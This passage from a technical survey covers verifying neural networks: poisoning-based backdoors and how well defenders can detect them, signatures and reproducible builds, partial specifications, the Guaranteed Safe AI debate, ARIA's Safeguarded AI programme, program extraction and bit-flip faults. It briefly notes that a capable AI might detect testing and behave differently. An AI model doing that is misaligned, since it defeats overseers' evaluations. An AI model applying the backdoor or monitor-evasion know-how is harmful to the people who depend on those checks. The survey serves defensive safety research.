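Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a more common kind of attack can't achieve the same secrecy. In this attack, the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the network only through the labels of the training examples. The argument has three steps:

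1. Training succeeds in installing the backdoor only if the network learns the rule from the labelled examples.
2. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.
3. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't install it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

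Kaneko's result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker uses the random numbers or sets the weights directly. It also requires a defender who already has many examples of triggers from the same source as the attacker's, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar network usually has none. The result is about recovering the rule from such examples, not detecting a backdoor.

Controlling how the training runs addresses the second result of Goldwasser and colleagues more directly. If the customer supplies the random numbers, and an independent party can repeat the training and get exactly the same weights, the trainer can't tamper with the random numbers unnoticed. Getting the same weights requires a fixed number format and summation order, and a full repetition takes about as much computation as the original training. Repeating the training also doesn't protect against poisoned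 training data, because it would use the same data.

### Signatures and reproducible builds

Developers normally protect files with digital signatures. A developer signs the released model, and the device checks the signature before loading it. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the key holder signed it. If training produced a backdoor, or the doubled weights from the earlier example, the signed file contains them too, and the signature is still valid.

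What a signature covers depends on the implementation. With standalone generated C, a signature on the executable also covers the weights, but an inference engine and its model file need separate signatures. On a GPU, the signature on the shipped file doesn't cover any machine code the driver produces at run time.

A reproducible build gives the same binary, bit for bit, from the same source, tools and settings. Independent people can then compile the reviewed source and check that the result matches the shipped program. This would expose an altered compiler like ImpNet's if at least one person used a clean compiler. If they all used the altered compiler, their binaries would match and all contain the backdoor. Rebuilding would also fail to expose a model that becomes malicious under an official compiler, because every correct rebuild would reproduce the malicious program.

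The table lists the checks that can reveal hidden behaviour in each location and some that would miss it.

| Location | Checks that can reveal it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | File scanners, monitored runs, restricted loaders | Reviews of the graph or the weights |
| Graph | Comparison with the intended architecture, data-flow analysis | File scanners, most tests on ordinary inputs |
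| Output of an altered compiler | Comparison with a clean build, translation validation | Any check of the model file or source code alone |
| Output of an official compiler | Analysis of the compiled program that covers the trigger | Tests before compilation, reproducible builds |
| Weights | Robustness proofs near particular inputs; for poisoned labels, learning the rule from known triggers | Code review, decompilation, signatures; for some backdoors, every efficient test |

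## What can still go wrong when the code is faithful to the model?

A faithful program reproduces the trained function, including its mistakes. If training gave the |x1 − x2| network the doubled weights from the earlier example, a generator can copy them into C exactly, CompCert can compile the C correctly, and a comparison with the trained model will find no difference. The program will still return 2 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). That output is an error only with respect to a specification that the network should compute a distance.

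For most networks nobody can write such a statement in full, so developers verify partial ones.

### What the usual specifications leave out

The best partial specifications come from people who know the task. The ACAS Xu network receives five measurements of another aircraft's distance, direction and speed, and gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. Property 3 is the rule mentioned earlier, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This rule is written for a verifier as a range for each of the five measurements and a condition on the output.

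Property 3 excludes one of the five advisories in one region of the input space. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, even where turning left leads into the other aircraft. The property also concerns only a single advisory. The network's inputs and outputs alone can't determine whether two aircraft miss each other, because that depends on a series of advisories, how the pilots respond and how both aircraft move.

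Local robustness requires much less knowledge of the task. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if

```
‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε   implies   ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ
```

for every x, where ε and δ are small constants and ‖·‖ measures distance. Take x̂ = (3, 5), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. The correct network returns 2 there, and no permitted change moves its output by more than about 0.14. The network with doubled weights returns 4, and its output moves by at most about 0.28. Both are robust, because the definition compares the network's outputs only with each other and never with the true distance.

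A proof of robustness around x̂ also covers only inputs near x̂. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use, which researchers call the data manifold, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise definition. Specifications commonly cover a small region around each training example instead. A photograph taken in weather absent from the training data may lie outside all of those regions, and the proofs then don't apply to it.

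Requiring robustness everywhere doesn't solve this, because a classifier that uses more than one label must change its answer somewhere, and an input right beside that boundary can't be robust. One proposed refinement therefore permits non-robust behaviour close to the boundary.

Even a simple property takes care to write correctly. VNN-LIB, the standard query language for network verifiers, has no variables for whole images, so the one-line formula above takes a couple of thousand lines for an image classifier. VNN-LIB queries can only test whether a solution exists, so the user has to rewrite "for every x" by hand as a search for a violation. A mistake in either step can give a valid proof of the wrong property.

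### Requirements in metres, networks in scaled numbers

Engineers state requirements in physical units, while networks usually receive scaled numbers without units. Proofs about one are difficult to connect to proofs about the other, a problem that *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) calls the embedding gap. Its example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. A neural controller takes the current reading s and the previous reading t, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, so it must stay within 3 metres of the centre.

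Using the paper's equations for the car's movement, one can work out where the car will be one step later:

```
next position  =  (c + 2s − t)  −  2 × (error in s)  +  (error in t)  +  (change in wind)
```

The two sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the wind at most 1. If the bracket stays strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, and the same argument applies to the next step. The controller therefore only needs to keep c + 2s − t between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever s and t both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

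The network never receives s and t. Other code first converts positions from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1, with a = (s + 4)/8 and b = (t + 4)/8. In these terms the condition becomes:

```
0.09375 ≤ a ≤ 0.90625   and   0.09375 ≤ b ≤ 0.90625
imply   2.75 < c + 16a − 8b < 5.25
```

A road engineer could check the version in metres but would have trouble recognising this one. The safety argument also depends on the conversion. If the deployed program divided by 10 instead of 8, then for a car 3 metres off centre the network would receive the input meant for a car only 1.6 metres off. The car could then leave the road even though the proof about the network was still valid.

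Daggitt and colleagues divide the whole proof into three claims:

1. Any controller that satisfies the condition in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that satisfies the scaled condition, combined with the conversion, satisfies the condition in metres.
3. This particular network satisfies the scaled condition.

They proved the first in the proof assistant Agda and the third with the network verifier Marabou. Neither kind of tool suits the second. Network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant someone would have to write out and handle a scaled condition that may involve tens of thousands of inputs.

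Their tool, Vehicle, automates this step. The user writes the condition once, in metres, together with the conversion function. Vehicle produces a loss function that steers training towards the condition, two queries for Marabou (one for each limit) and a statement for Agda. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the loss function and the queries correspond to the original condition, but they haven't proved the same for the export to Agda.

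The Agda proof doesn't contain the network. It relies on Vehicle's report that Marabou verified the network, and it stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, so that the proof fails if someone retrains the network and replaces the file. A checkable certificate from Marabou would be stronger evidence, which the team is exploring.

Vehicle also assumes real arithmetic. In the car example, the error allowances add up to exactly 3 metres and leave no room for rounding error. An excess of a millionth of a metre wouldn't matter to a driver, but it would break the proof. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and point out a larger limit, which is that Vehicle needs a condition to start from, and image recognition and language processing rarely offer one.

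### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

The missing specification is also central to a dispute about much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI should come with quantitative guarantees about its effects on the world. They propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically what the system's outputs would cause, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the system stays within the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

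Their main argument is that testing can't justify the level of confidence that society expects for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Theory has made other technologies safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the later failure rate was below 0.4% per decade.

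Under the proposal, a verifier can check each output, such as a plan or a piece of code, before it has any effect, and reject whatever it can't prove safe. This doesn't require anyone to understand or verify the network itself, and it could be far easier than proving something about billions of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the task with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well.

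In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, raises three objections. First, even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle, and treating those parameters as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. Second, if a proof relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. Third, some proposals need science that doesn't exist. He says that proving a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences that are safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

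The first objection is weaker than the other two. Researchers have applied Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters, though only for robustness and in real arithmetic, and a verifier that checks outputs doesn't need to analyze the weights. The objection about world models is harder to answer, because a proof can't be more reliable than its premises. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand.

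The proposal's supporters acknowledge that specifying harm is at least as difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Even if the specification required only that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

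*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, replies to such points that a world model has to be sound but not exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof that nothing overheats. Where human behaviour is unpredictable, the model can allow for a set of behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for each of them. Monitoring during operation can detect when reality departs from the model and hand control to a simpler backup.

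The backup can also simplify the specification. In the car example, an advanced controller could steer freely as long as a simple, trusted controller could still bring the car back from wherever it would be two steps later. The verifier would only have to check that recovery remained possible over those two steps, which partly addresses the concern about long horizons.

The strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit, so regulators and critics can examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if no adequate world model is possible, probably no method can ensure that the system meets the specification.

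In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the method is feasible, but general AI systems to show that it is important. He considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea but asks why anybody would need it if they had a guarantee. He calls the agenda "vaporware" and wants a demonstration. Another commenter asks how one would build a sound model of human psychology, which a proof that an AI won't manipulate people would presumably require. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be sound, but the verifier might then have to reject almost everything the AI says.

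Much of the disagreement disappears when the specification is narrow. If the specification is a fixed list of pathogens, building a synthesiser that provably can't make any sequence on the list is a demanding but ordinary engineering goal. Proving that a synthesiser makes nothing harmful requires a theory of what harms people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both kinds of guarantee, but there is much better evidence that the first is feasible.

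### Results from 2025 and 2026

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest practical test of these ideas, and it has changed course. Its original aims were to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

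In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, says it cancelled a planned machine-learning project because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, leaving a dedicated team less to add. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from that work to verification tools and considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

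The change partly fits both sides' arguments. It reflects confidence that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. But a firewall is software with a fairly clear purpose, and Hatfield-Dodds already favoured using AI to write verified software. He denied that this could replace work on the safety of AI itself. Verifying a firewall would not show whether anyone can specify harm.

The specification also matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proving, and wants tools that help people find gaps in them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, finds that when language models translate requirements from ordinary language into formal ones, the results are usually well-formed but often don't mean what the author intended.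 A verifier will accept such a specification, and the proof then gives false assurance.

The survey found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and still useful in practice. Runtime monitoring was the only approach already used in production, and its guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

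Research on world models is similarly mixed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which agents learn world models with a measurable error. A verifier would need that measurement to account for the model's mistakes, but the paper presents its full proposal as a vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in memory, planning or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions.

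*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that, for any sound verification system, some individual cases contain more information than the system can handle, however much computing power is available. If that is correct, no verifier can settle every case. This is less of a problem for the guaranteed-safety proposal, which can reject whatever it fails to prove, and whose supporters want to build systems that are easy to verify.

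### Turning weights into readable programs

Another proposal is to replace the network with an ordinary program that does the same job. For the small network with doubled weights, the result might be:

```python
def net(x1, x2):
    if x1 >= x2:
        return x1 - x2
    return 2 * (x2 - x1)
```

The error is now easy to see, because a reviewer who knows that the function should compute a distance would ask about the 2, which looked like any other weight before. A software verifier could also handle this program, but it runs out of time on networks with a few hundred weights.

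In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama described VIPER, an early method for turning a control network into a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons that ends in an action. The tree learns by imitating the network, with more weight given to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm. They extracted a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong and proved that it never loses, and they proved that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the original networks, but the tasks were small, with states that a few numbers can describe. A tree that compared individual pixels would be much harder to read.

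*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that analyzes the internal values of a recurrent network. Such a network reads its input step by step and carries some numbers from each step to the next. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to carry a 0 or a 1. MIPS looks for whole numbers hidden in the internal values, tabulates how they change at each step, and searches for a short formula that fits the table. It then writes the result as Python code.

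MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30 but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The two approaches therefore complemented each other at the time, though these were tasks that a short program can solve.

Language models have since become much better at writing programs directly. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That toolkit was already conventional software, so the result doesn't show that a model could reimplement what a trained network has learned.

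Some of that knowledge may not have a readable form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but could not program how she recognises her mother's face. Hatfield-Dodds similarly expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. Extraction is therefore most promising for controllers and algorithms, which are also easiest to specify, and least promising for perception, which usually lacks a specification.

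A proof about a program extracted from a neural network covers only that program. If the developer deploys the network instead, the proof applies only to the extent that someone has shown the two agree. Deploying the program avoids this problem, but the program may perform worse than the network because of what was lost in extraction.

### Faults below the code

Even a correct program with the right weights can return a wrong answer if the hardware fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

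The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In the correct |x1 − x2| network, the first unit multiplies x1 by 1. The table shows how flipping a single bit of that weight affects the binary32 program on the input (5, 3), for which the correct output is 2.

| Flipped bit | The weight 1 becomes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the significand | 1.0000001 | 2.0000005 |
| Highest stored bit of the significand | 1.5 | 4.5 |
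| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | Infinity | Infinity |
| Sign | −1 | 0 |

For the input (0, −3), multiplying the same infinite weight by zero gives NaN. The ReLU from the first C listing turns the NaN into 0, so the program returns 0 instead of 3. This error is harder to notice than an infinite output because 0 looks like an ordinary result.

Large networks can be just as sensitive. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues examined 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit reduced accuracy by more than 90%. Quantisation limits the damage from one flip, because an 8-bit integer can't become infinite, but it doesn't stop an attacker who chooses the bits. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan reduced the accuracy of a quantised image classifier from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping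 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accidental faults in the weights of such a network are usually harmless.

A signature check when the program loads the model can't detect a bit that flips later. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, and the program can also periodically recompute a checksum of the weights. Neither helps if the memory is correct but the processor miscalculates. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traces missing files at Facebook to a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The processor raised no error and got many similar calculations right. Such a processor could also silently corrupt a network's output, and no proof about the source code or the binary would reveal it.

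Dalrymple and colleagues describe a long-term remedy in which every component, from sensors to processors, comes with a proof based on physics and reveals any tampering. A more familiar remedy is to run the network on two processors and compare the results. This works best if both add numbers in the same order, so that their results should match exactly. If each processor fails at most once in n runs and the failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² runs. The doubled weights make both processors return 2 for the input (0, 1), so in that case the failures aren't independent.
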